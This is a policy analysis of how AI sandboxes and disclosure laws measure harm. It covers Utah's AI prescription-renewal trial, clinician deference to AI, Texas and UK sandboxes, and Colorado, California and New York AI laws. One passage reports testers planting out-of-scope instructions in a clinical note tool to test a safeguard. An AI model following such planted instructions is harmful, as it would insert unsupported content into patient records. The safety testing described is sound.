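Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets a numerical standard for moving to the next stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

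A system whose true agreement rate is 97%, which is below both marks, would average 7.5 disagreements in 250 cases, but it could have fewer by chance. The chance of exactly k disagreements is C(n, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where d is the true disagreement rate (here 0.03) and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Summing this for k = 0 to 4 gives about 13%, so roughly one in eight such systems would pass.

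| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the 98% mark (250 cases) | Chance of passing the 99% mark (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.001% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The two marks together are demanding, since a system needs a true agreement rate of about 99.5% to pass both comfortably. Their weakness is that the lower mark comes first. A system with a true rate of 97% that passed the 98% mark would almost certainly fail the 99% one, but by then about 30 disputed renewals would have gone to pharmacies. A system that passes the first stage with exactly four disagreements could have a true agreement rate as low as 96.4%, at 95% confidence.

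### Why agreement is a poor stand-in for harm

Physicians disagree with each other too, but the analysis so far counts every disagreement with a reviewer as a failure by the AI. Suppose two careful doctors would make the same decision on 95% of requests. An AI as good as either of them would also agree with a reviewer about 95% of the time, and it would pass Legion's 98% mark in only about one of every 200 attempts. Doctors may agree more often on Legion's cases, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* limits the system to stable patients on existing drugs. If a system does reach 99%, it could be because the cases were easy or because the reviewers were deferring to the AI.

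The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic cited a study its founders co-wrote, which covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Neither figure measures agreement on prescription renewals.

Experiments give good reason to worry about deference. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

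| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't transfer directly to Utah, because the AI was simulated and reading a mammogram is a different job from approving a refill. But other studies have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no help. It also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to check, which is a concern for reviewers who see only the notes the AI collected. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians deferred to a large language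 model even when it was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. The problem may therefore have little to do with machines themselves, since seeing any answer first seems to be enough to cause it.

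The strength of the effect in a particular clinic is much harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats time pressure as one of the most dangerous conditions, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. Doctronic's reviewers weren't approving everything, since they wanted more information on 9% of the renewals it recommended.

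Still, reviewers who defer to the AI can make a pass mark unreliable. An AI that makes the wrong decision in 5% of cases has a 0.5% chance of passing Legion's first stage if reviewers catch every error and raise no other objections. If they catch only three errors in ten, the measured agreement rate rises to 98.5% and the chance of passing rises to 68%, even though the AI's error rate is the same.

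Pre-issuance review also prevents harm that the trial is supposed to count. Suppose an unsupervised tool would seriously harm one patient in 250, and reviewing physicians stop nine in ten of those cases. The trial would then have a 90% chance of finishing its first 250 cases with no serious harm, compared with 37% without the physicians.

Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would miss some harms. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other problems. If the AI correctly renews a patient's blood-pressure prescription for a year but nobody finds the patient's early diabetes, every renewal still counts as agreement between the AI and the reviewer.

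Finally, early users of a new service may differ from later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias in users" of Doctronic's tool. Suppose the risk of serious harm is 1 in 10,000 for straightforward patients and 1 in 200 for frail patients on many drugs. If frail patients make up 10% of early users and 30% of later ones, the overall risk rises from about 6 to 16 in 10,000, even if the software doesn't change.

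### What defenders of small trials get right

A staged trial is meant to find a tool's common faults with little review, before many people are exposed to them, not to prove that the tool is safe in all but one case in 10,000. It does this well. If the software misreads one label in 20, a physician has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once in 59 cases, while every prescription still needs a human signature. In its April letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce stressed that the AI office can change or cancel the trial if the tool misses its safety benchmarks. Requiring 30,000 fully reviewed cases up front would take 2,500 hours of physician time at five minutes each, and few companies would agree to that.

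Physicians can also keep gathering evidence after the intensive stages. If they review a 10% sample, they will have checked another 3,000 cases by the time the tool has handled 30,000, which gives them a good chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases. By then, the fault will also have affected about 30 patients, and about 27 of their renewals will have had no review.

Defenders of the trial also fairly complain that it is held to a stricter standard than doctors are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that there is little national data on how closely doctors look at each refill they approve, and no clinic has to show 98% agreement to continue. Patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. The office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, although that covers every reason for missing a dose,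 including cost and forgetting. Mello, who is critical of much of the trial's design, agrees that the access problem is real and says the experiment deserves analysis rather than dismissal. An article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) called the trial "sorely needed" because real-world data on medical AI are so scarce.

This is a strong case for running the trial but a weaker one for ending full review after 1,250 patients, because unless someone has measured ordinary renewals, we can't know whether the AI matches them. Comparing rates of serious harm directly would take a far bigger study. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 500, using the usual 5% significance test.

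### What a better design would add

A trial of 1,250 cases can't measure rare harms well, but it could measure errors much better than Utah's published results do. The easiest improvement is to hide the AI's recommendation until the physician has made a decision. The physician could then see the recommendation and reconsider. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure that fits this set-up, the share of correct judgments that people abandon after seeing a wrong machine output.

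The state also needs a human baseline. It could mix ordinary renewals by Utah doctors with the AI's, remove anything that identifies the source, and have independent physicians grade them all. That would show how often doctors make the same mistakes and provide data to answer the complaint about double standards.

Seeded test cases would help most with rare dangers. Testers can invent 100 patients who take a blood thinner and forget to mention a recent operation, then send their requests through the system. If the AI escalates all 100, the rule of three puts its failure rate in that situation below 3%. If the situation arises in one real request in 1,000, the risk from this fault is below 3 in 100,000. An ordinary trial would need 100,000 cases without a failure to show as much. Testers can also check the reviewers by slipping wrong recommendations for invented patients into their queue and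 counting how many they catch. But testers can only seed dangers they have thought of.

For the others, someone has to ask the patients. Staff could contact all 1,250 after 30 and 90 days, ask about side effects and hospital visits, and check hospital records with the patients' permission. If they reached 90% of the patients and found no serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be about 0.27%, compared with 2.4% for a company that hears about only one injury in ten. The 0.27% limit holds only if patients who don't answer are no more likely to be in the hospital than those who do.

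## Sandboxes in Texas, in Utah's legal market and in British medicine

Utah's AI office decides for each product what the company must report. Reports on ElizaChat's mental-health app have focused on how well its safeguards work, according to the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). This approach lets the office ask about the dangers that matter most for each product, but it makes the results hard to combine across products. Texas instead set one short list of reporting requirements in law for every company. Utah's courts, which run a separate sandbox for legal services, counted services and complaints. Britain's medicines regulator had companies test their products for specific faults and then published the results.

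### Texas's two programs

The Texas Department of Information Resources runs two AI sandboxes. One lets private companies test AI systems without a license or registration they would otherwise need. The other helps public bodies try out AI with their vendors.

Neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish a company in the private program for breaking a waived rule during the test, and the department can extend the usual 36-month limit for good cause. In return, Texas requires the company to submit a quarterly report with performance metrics for the system, updates on how the system mitigates its risks, and feedback from consumers and other affected people "that are using" it. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software isn't using that software, so the company might not have to report the tenant's complaint.

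The list doesn't include the number of cases or the number of people harmed. A company could meet the requirement by reporting 97% accuracy, describing its content filter and attaching some customer comments. The omission is odd because applicants must explain how they would mitigate any adverse consequences of the test, but they don't have to state in their quarterly reports whether there were any. A state agency can recommend removing a company from the sandbox if its system poses an undue risk to public safety, but the agency may have to find evidence of that risk outside the quarterly reports.

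The department must send the legislature an annual report with the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of their systems, and any recommended changes to the law. It must also keep confidential any trade secrets, intellectual property and "other sensitive information", a phrase the statute doesn't define. If only two or three companies take part, an overall figure would come close to revealing each company's results, so the department would have a reason to keep the figure vague.

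The private program seems to have barely started. The law requires the department to create it in consultation with a new AI council, but in late August 2026 the state was still waiting for appointments to that council, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The article gives no number of private participants. The six agencies in its title belong to the public-sector program, and their work was at an early stage. Neither program appears to have published a report by December 2026. The statute sets no date for the private program's first annual report, so that report isn't necessarily late.

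The public-sector program would reveal little about harm from AI in use even if it published everything. The Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2025) describes the program's purpose as research, development, training, testing and "other pre-deployment activities". The department's director, Tony Sauerhoff, told its board that he knew of no AI-related breach of state systems, and that staff can tear down a test environment and delete its data afterwards. Deletion protects personal information, but it would also destroy the evidence needed to investigate a failure unless staff save the logs first. The department has added questions to its 2026 technology review about AI that agencies already use, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

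### Complaints in Utah's legal-services sandbox

The Utah Supreme Court's sandbox lets businesses other than traditional law firms provide legal services, sometimes through software. The court was mainly concerned that clients might get a wrong or unsuitable legal result, fail to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service they didn't need.

By December 2021, participants had reported seven complaints to the Innovation Office (2021), which supervised them. The office put this at about one complaint for every 1,817 services, which implies roughly 12,700 services. Unlike the published results of Utah's prescription trial, these figures include both a count and a denominator. With so few complaints, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4,500 services to one in 900. The figure also dates from the sandbox's early period. In January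 2026 the court's reform committee was still revising a draft interim report on how the sandbox had developed.

The ratio covers all services together, so it can't show how often software or AI went wrong. For example, if software delivered 1% of the services, or 127 of them, and caused one of the seven complaints, its complaint rate would be one in 127, about 14 times the overall rate. To measure the complaint rate for AI, the office would need to count the services that AI delivered and the complaints about them separately.

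The ratio also depends on what counts as a service. A company that records each form in a divorce as a separate service will seem to attract fewer complaints than one that records the whole divorce as a single service. A complaint also isn't the same as a harm. The office linked the first complaint to an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, but it didn't link the second to any of the three harms.

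Complaints that clients never make are a bigger problem. End-of-life planning, which includes writing wills, made up 8.2% of services. A client usually can't tell an invalid will from a valid one, and the mistake may come to light only after the client has died. Accidents and injuries made up another 14.7%. Someone who settles an injury claim for half its value may be happy with the service because they don't know the claim was worth more. People are much more likely to complain about a missed court date or a double charge, because they can see what went wrong.

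If all seven complaints had involved real harm, and only one harmed client in 20 had complained, the sandbox would have harmed about 140 clients, or one for every 91 services. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably differs between errors in wills and errors about court dates. The office could estimate the rate of serious mistakes without relying on clients to notice them by asking independent lawyers to read a random sample of finished work. If the lawyers read 300 files and found no serious mistakes, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%.

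### The AI Airlock's eleven products

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, including AI with a medical purpose. It set up the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where its rules fit AI badly. Four products completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025, and seven took part in a second phase that ended in March 2026.

| Phase | Product | What it does | Main problem examined |
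|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | AutoImpression | Drafts the conclusions of radiology reports | Whether invented reports and an AI judge can be used in testing |
| Pilot | SmartGuideline | Answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines | Fabricated and inconsistent answers |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | Prepares information for cancer-team meetings | How to explain its output |
| Pilot | FAMOS | Monitors other AI tools in hospitals | Drift and over-reliance |
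| Second | TORTUS | Transcribes consultations and drafts notes | Unsupported statements that could affect care |
| Second | Nu and Aegis | Coach people who are losing weight, and check the coach's messages | When a wellness product becomes a medical device |
| Second | Safe Summarisation | Summarizes hospital notes | Monitoring and updates |
| Second | Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | Monitoring when patients are few |
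| Second | DeepX AI | Triages possible skin cancers | Differences between skin tones |
| Second | PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyzes tissue slides for cancer | Choosing measures of performance |
| Second | Octopath | Analyzes tissue slides for cancer | Changes in performance over time |

The Airlock differs greatly from Utah's prescription trial. In the pilot's hospital tests, doctors used the AI alongside their normal work but did not base decisions about patients on it, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Those tests could measure faulty outputs but not injuries. In the second phase, four of the seven products (Nu and Aegis, Eye2Gene, DeepX AI and Octopath) went only through workshops, in which experts discussed how the rules would apply to them, so the evidence on those four is mostly informed opinion.

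In the second phase, the companies and health bodies that made the products also ran the tests and analyzed the data, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). MHRA helped choose the hypotheses and methods. The figures are therefore not independent, even though a regulator published them, but the case studies give enough detail for an outsider to find weaknesses in them.

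### Fabricated answers and unsupported notes

To prevent fabrication, SmartGuideline retrieves passages from trusted sources, mainly national clinical guidelines and drug information, and a language model writes the answer from them. In the main test, doctors answered clinical questions with the help of either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which they were using. Evaluators checked 436 outputs from each and found no fabrications from SmartGuideline and 23 (5.3%) from ChatGPT-4o. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true rate could be as high as 0.7%.

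An earlier version hadn't fabricated anything either, but it had failed to answer 35 of 413 questions, or 8.5%. Its strict safety rules made it struggle when questions were worded slightly differently. Its maker, AutoMedica, improved it partly by adding more drug information, and the later version failed on five of 436. Wording still affected the later version, which could list the "signs" that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral but gave no answer about the "referral criteria". The two versions would have scored the same on a count of fabrications alone.

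The risk scores in the case study are less convincing. AutoMedica multiplied a score for how likely an error was by a score for how severe it would be, and gave SmartGuideline's fabrications the lowest score on both because it had found none. Finding none is evidence that fabrications are rare, but not that they would be mild, since an invented drug dose is just as dangerous whichever tool produces it.

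TORTUS drafts a clinical note from a recording of a consultation. In the second phase, which produced a more worrying number, its maker split each note into short passages and checked whether the transcript, or anything the clinician had typed in, supported them. It then used a language model to assess whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. One draft recorded advice the clinician had never given, to seek help if symptoms got worse.

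With the product's two safeguards off, 39% of notes from real consultations had at least one such passage, compared with 20% with both on. The flagged passages made up only 2.9% of the average note without the safeguards and about 1.3% with them. A vendor could therefore make the same notes look better than a critic would by citing the share of text flagged instead of the share of notes affected.

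Both figures come from a test of drafts, which clinicians have to review before they enter the patient's record, so neither is a rate of harm. The language model also seems to have flagged almost every unsupported passage as able to affect care. In a larger sample of real notes, with the safeguards off, about 3.0% of passages had no support and 2.9% were flagged as able to affect care. The result is therefore closer to a rate of unsupported statements than to a rate of dangerous ones.

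There is also good reason to doubt a language model as the only judge. In the AutoImpression study, two radiologists checked a model's scores for 70 drafted conclusions and disagreed with 25% of its accuracy judgments and 35% of its completeness judgments. The model tended to give higher scores to drafts that recommended further care, even when the radiologists thought the recommendation inappropriate. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concluded that this kind of judging isn't sufficient by itself. TORTUS processed the real consultations without storing them, which protected patients' privacy but would make its results difficult for an auditor to recheck.

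One of the two safeguards compares the draft with the consultation and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. It worked in both simulated and real consultations. The other blocks instructions that fall outside the tool's job, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. It helped in the simulations, where testers had planted such instructions in every case, but it had no significant effect in real use because clinicians rarely try to manipulate the tool.

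### Drift and over-reliance

An AI tool's performance can also drift after launch, as patients, equipment or the underlying model change. Newton's Tree built FAMOS to catch this early. The FAMOS dashboard tracks the quality of an AI tool's input data, its outputs and how often staff agree with them. The company tried FAMOS on chest X-ray tools at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow.

Readers' agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. The MHRA treated the rise as a possible sign of over-reliance. The four readers in Glasgow were all trainees, and some of their sessions fell at night or early in the morning. Three of the four in Leeds were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and they worked normal hours. But this was an interim analysis of a small group, and a single reader could have caused most of the trend.

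Utah uses the same measurement in the opposite way, reducing physician review of Legion's psychiatric-refill tool once the tool reaches a high agreement rate. At its workshop, DeepX AI asked whether a company could plan in advance to reduce clinicians' checks in stages. The MHRA concluded that removing a clinician's confirmation can change a device's risk even if the software stays the same.

An average can hide drift as well. Octopath's workshop discussed a model that detected about 91% of what it was meant to detect, above a 90% threshold, but varied noticeably from week to week. A quarterly report would show only the 91%. NHS England, which makes Safe Summarisation, found that language models "actively resist standard drift detection". It suggested recording how long clinicians spend on each summary and how much they edit it, but it would need data over a long period to tell whether clinicians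 were becoming careless. Technical experts told the Airlock's evaluators that testing should last six to 12 months, but companies in the second phase had six months.

MHRA doesn't expect trials to find every problem. Its pilot report warned that people often discover drift and over-reliance only after harm has occurred, if they discover them at all. The UK has two routes for reporting problems with devices: the Yellow Card scheme, mainly for patients and users, and an online system for manufacturers. MHRA found that both are underused. After the second phase, it recommended considering how to strengthen incident reporting for AI devices.

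### Which design produced usable data

Only Utah's legal-services sandbox published a count of problems from real customers along with the amount of use behind it.

| Sandbox | Count of failures | Denominator | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, private companies | Not on the statutory list | Not on the statutory list | None apparent by December 2026 |
| Texas, public bodies | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent by December 2026 |
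| Utah legal services | Seven complaints by December 2021 | About 12,700 services | Monthly reports |
| UK AI Airlock | Faulty outputs, for some products | Answers, notes or passages tested | Detailed reports and case studies |

The Airlock's counts are better evidence about the products, because people or software checked the outputs instead of waiting for complaints. Utah's count covers real customers but includes only the problems they noticed and reported. A stronger scheme would record every use, as Utah's courts did, and have independent experts check a random sample of the results. Texas may not need a new law to try this, because the department could reasonably read "metrics for the artificial intelligence system's performance" to include the number of cases, the number that went wrong and how the company found out.

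## Impact assessments and inventories of government AI

Sandboxes cover only companies that volunteer, while impact assessments and inventories are meant to cover everyone who uses AI for important decisions, including organizations that would rather not discuss it. Colorado passed a broad assessment law in 2024 but replaced it before any assessments were due. California surveyed its state agencies about their high-risk systems the same year, and this first survey found none.

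### What Colorado would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether they got a job or a home. It required the "deployer", the organization using the system, to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. The assessment also had to describe how the deployer measured performance, what limitations it knew about, and how it would monitor the system after launch.

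After a substantial change to the system, the deployer had to state in the impact assessment how far its actual use had matched the developer's intended uses. For example, a landlord who bought software to verify references and then used it to rank tenants would have had to record that use.

Few people would have read the impact assessment. The deployer would have had to keep it for at least three years after it stopped using the system. The attorney general could have required the deployer to hand over a copy within 90 days, but the act exempted that copy from Colorado's open-records law. The public would have seen only a summary on the deployer's website of the types of system in use and how the deployer managed the risk of discrimination.

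Customers of small businesses might have seen more. A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could skip its own assessment if it met certain conditions, including giving consumers any similar assessment it had received from the developer. Someone turned down by a small firm might therefore have read an assessment, though one written by the developer about its own product.

Two duties outside the assessment were the act's best source of evidence on harm. Deployers had to review each system every year to make sure it wasn't causing discrimination, and if they discovered that it had, they had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Without the review, a company that never looked for discrimination would have had nothing to report. Both duties covered only discrimination, so a tool that wrongly rejected a third of applicants from every group wouldn't have triggered a notice.

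### Why no assessment was ever due

The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 Governor Jared Polis signed a second law that moved the date to June 30, 2026, GovTech reported. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed the replacement law on May 14. The first assessments would have been due 47 days later.

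The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the annual assessments and the general duty of care, and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Its list of duties for deployers includes no equivalent of the old 90-day notice of discrimination.

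Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer whose tool materially influenced a decision against someone has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. These requirements are a sensible response, at least in principle, to the problem of reviewers deferring to the tool.

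These reviews could produce better evidence than the assessments would have. Suppose a property manager refuses 10,000 rental applications with a tool's help, 800 people ask for a review, and reviewers reverse 200 of the refusals. The manager then knows that at least 2% of the refusals were wrong in a human reviewer's opinion, and that a quarter of the contested ones were. However, the act's record-keeping rule doesn't mention reversals, and only requires deployers to keep for three years the records they reasonably need to show compliance.

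The new act also excludes fraud-prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision. A fraud score can stop someone's income just as a formal refusal can. This happened in 2020 to hundreds of thousands of Californians with valid unemployment claims.

Insurers were largely outside the 2024 act too. The act treated an insurer as compliant if it was subject to Colorado's separate insurance statute and the commissioner's rules under that statute, so even a working version of the act would have produced little information about insurance algorithms.

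### Assessments in California and Canada

California's privacy regulations require businesses to write risk assessments, including when they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. A business must describe its purpose, the personal information involved, the benefits, the possible harms to consumers and its safeguards. It has until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. The summaries that businesses file with the privacy agency will show how much paperwork they did but not how well their systems worked. The agency can demand the full assessments, so an investigator may eventually learn much more than the public.

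Canada's federal government has a longer public record. Its Treasury Board adopted a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment in 2019. Federal departments must complete it and publish the results for automated decision systems covered by the board's rules. Answers about the decision, the people affected and the data add to a risk score, while answers about consultation, testing and other safeguards add to a mitigation score. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the risk score falls by 15%. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

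A hypothetical system that decides small grant applications might score 55% for risk, which puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department reports enough safeguards to earn the deduction, the score drops to about 47%, which is level II, where the system can decide without direct human involvement. The department's own description of its safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. This may be reasonable if the system was tested well, but readers can't tell from the published level whether it was. To check the forecast, they would need a later count of the system's decisions and how many were wrong.

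### California's empty inventory

An inventory requires less of an agency than an assessment does. The agency only has to list and describe its systems, so one might expect few mistakes.

California's 2023 inventory law covers automated systems that assist or replace human discretion in decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", including those about education, jobs, health care and criminal justice. The California Department of Technology asked 204 state agencies whether they had any such systems and received 198 replies, all of them no (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

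CalMatters (2025) pointed to two systems that seemed to qualify. The state's corrections department used COMPAS, software that assesses prisoners' needs and risk of reoffending. The Employment Development Department had used fraud-scoring tools from Thomson Reuters on unemployment claims. Over the 2020 holidays, it paused benefits for 1.1 million people after the tools scored their claims. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims, more than half, were legitimate.

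When CalMatters asked whether these systems counted, the state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said it was up to the agencies to interpret the law. Even when his department knew about a contract, he said, it didn't know whether or how the agency was using the software. Legislative staff had estimated that a proposed law requiring risk assessments of similar systems would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat couldn't fully explain the mismatch but suggested that agencies might be considering future systems.

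The California Department of Technology's second survey, reported in its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), covered 182 agencies. That was fewer than before, partly because the department now counted California State University as one agency instead of counting each campus separately. It excused seven agencies, and the other 175 replied. This time, four agencies reported eight systems, with six in use, one in development and one abandoned.

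| System in use | What it does | Evidence of accuracy in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (corrections) | Recommends rehabilitation programs | Periodic independent studies; no results given |
| California Static Risk Assessment (corrections) | Predicts felony arrest within three years of release | University revalidation; no results given |
| Parole violation tracking (corrections) | Recommends sanctions and whether to end parole | Internal tests and a report on overrides; no results given |
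| Proctorio (state university) | Flags possible cheating in exams | None listed |
| Turnitin (state university) | Flags writing that AI may have produced | Mentions outside studies that found false positives; no rates given |
| UI Fraud Detect (employment) | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk | Agency monitors false positives; no results given |

Most of this growth can't come from new technology. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. For COMPAS at least, the department reversed its answer even though neither the system nor the legal definition had changed.

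The department attributed the longer list to more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies, according to KPBS. But the steps described in the inventory apply to agencies that had already declared a system. Ten agencies did so, and six withdrew their entries after discussing or reconsidering the definition. The withdrawals mostly look reasonable. The California Science Center, for example, had listed camera software whose automated features were switched off. This process is good at catching agencies that declare too much, but the inventory describes no similar interviews with the 165 agencies that declared nothing, where any missing systems would be.

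The six entries also contain almost nothing about harm. None reports how many people the system scored, how many scores were wrong or how many appeals succeeded. The entry for the fraud tool doesn't mention the 2020 pause, and its only statement on bias is that the agency would investigate and correct any that it found. Some of the missing figures must exist, because parole agents have to record a reason when they depart from the software's recommended sanction, and the corrections department uses a report on these overrides to look for trends. Publishing that report would show outsiders how often agents depart from the software's recommendations, as a share of all recommendations.

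The corrections department may find it especially hard to spot errors in the Static Risk Assessment. A score of 5 bars someone from the state's community reentry programs and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole. The department can't change an automated score, so a person who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported their criminal history. If the county corrects a wrongly recorded conviction, the error will look like a records problem, even though it harmed the prisoner through the score.

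The law leaves out the courts, the University of California and local governments. KPBS also found no mention of Poppy, the state's AI assistant for its employees, or of California State University's contract for ChatGPT. Those tools may not meet the definition if employees use them for tasks like drafting memos rather than deciding someone's benefits, but how employees use them can't be determined from a contract.

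### New York's checkbox and Texas's list

New York added an even simpler disclosure to the notice that employers planning a large layoff must file under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

After almost a year, no employer had ticked the box for AI-related layoffs on New York's layoff notices, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. By then the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. According to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026), the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting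 AI tools. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notices citing AI.

None of the 162 employers ticked the box. If they made their choices independently, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 2% of such employers would tick it. That is a fairly precise estimate of how often employers tick the box, but it doesn't measure how often AI contributes to layoffs.

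National figures suggest a large gap between the two. Giella cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which AI was a stated reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The comparison is rough because the national figure is a count of jobs and the New York figure is a count of employers. A few huge announcements could account for much of the 21%. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in public, since investors react better to automation than to lost customers. The national figure could therefore be too high, even if New York's is too low.

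The form's unclear requirements make it easy for employers to leave the checkbox blank. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, but National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the legislature never amended the statute to require it, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

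Many job losses will never appear on the form. One of the main triggers for filing is a layoff of at least 25 full-time workers who make up at least a third of a site's workforce. A company that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave, or that cuts five jobs a month, may never file one.

Other laws may do better. California's SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027, will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish quarterly totals. The law does not change the existing size thresholds or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Connecticut has required a similar disclosure since October 2026. In New York, supporters have urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey,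 Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A report on the whole workforce could include the unfilled vacancies that layoff notices miss.

Texas's survey of its own agencies has a more promising design. In early 2026 the Department of Information Resources asked agencies whether each business application they reported used AI, whether that AI needed "heightened scrutiny", and how they reduced the risks. GovTech reported in May that every agency had taken part and that the department expected a final report in the fall. It did not give the number of agencies or how many had declared an AI system, so nobody can yet compare the answers with known systems.

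Texas asks agencies about each application, so every "no" refers to a named product. A reviewer who knows that a vendor added an AI feature last year can look up that product and ask about it. California's survey left agencies to search for systems themselves, so a reviewer had nothing to check when an agency answered "none". Texas's method still depends on a complete list of applications and on someone at the agency knowing whether they use AI.

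### How to read a zero

An agency that files an empty return may have no such systems, may have systems that the definition leaves out, may not know what its vendor supplied, or may have a reason not to say. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to first list the relevant software from contracts, invoices, budgets and court cases, then ask the agency whether it uses each product, for what decisions, and why the product isn't in the return.

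| Explanation for the zero | What the investigator would find | Closest example in California |
|---|---|---|
| No such system | Nothing in use meets the definition | Science Center cameras with automated features switched off |
| Narrow definition | Agency knows the tool and can point to the words that exclude it | Department of Rehabilitation analytics, which it says only compile data |
| Ignorance | Vendor's records show a feature that agency staff didn't know about | None confirmed |
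| Reason not to say | Agency knew the tool qualified and left it out | None confirmed |

It is hard to believe that the corrections department didn't know it was using COMPAS, because state regulations require it to use a needs assessment of this kind. The department later accepted that COMPAS qualified under a definition that hadn't changed. So it either read the law narrowly in 2024 or was reluctant to report the system, and the published record doesn't show which.

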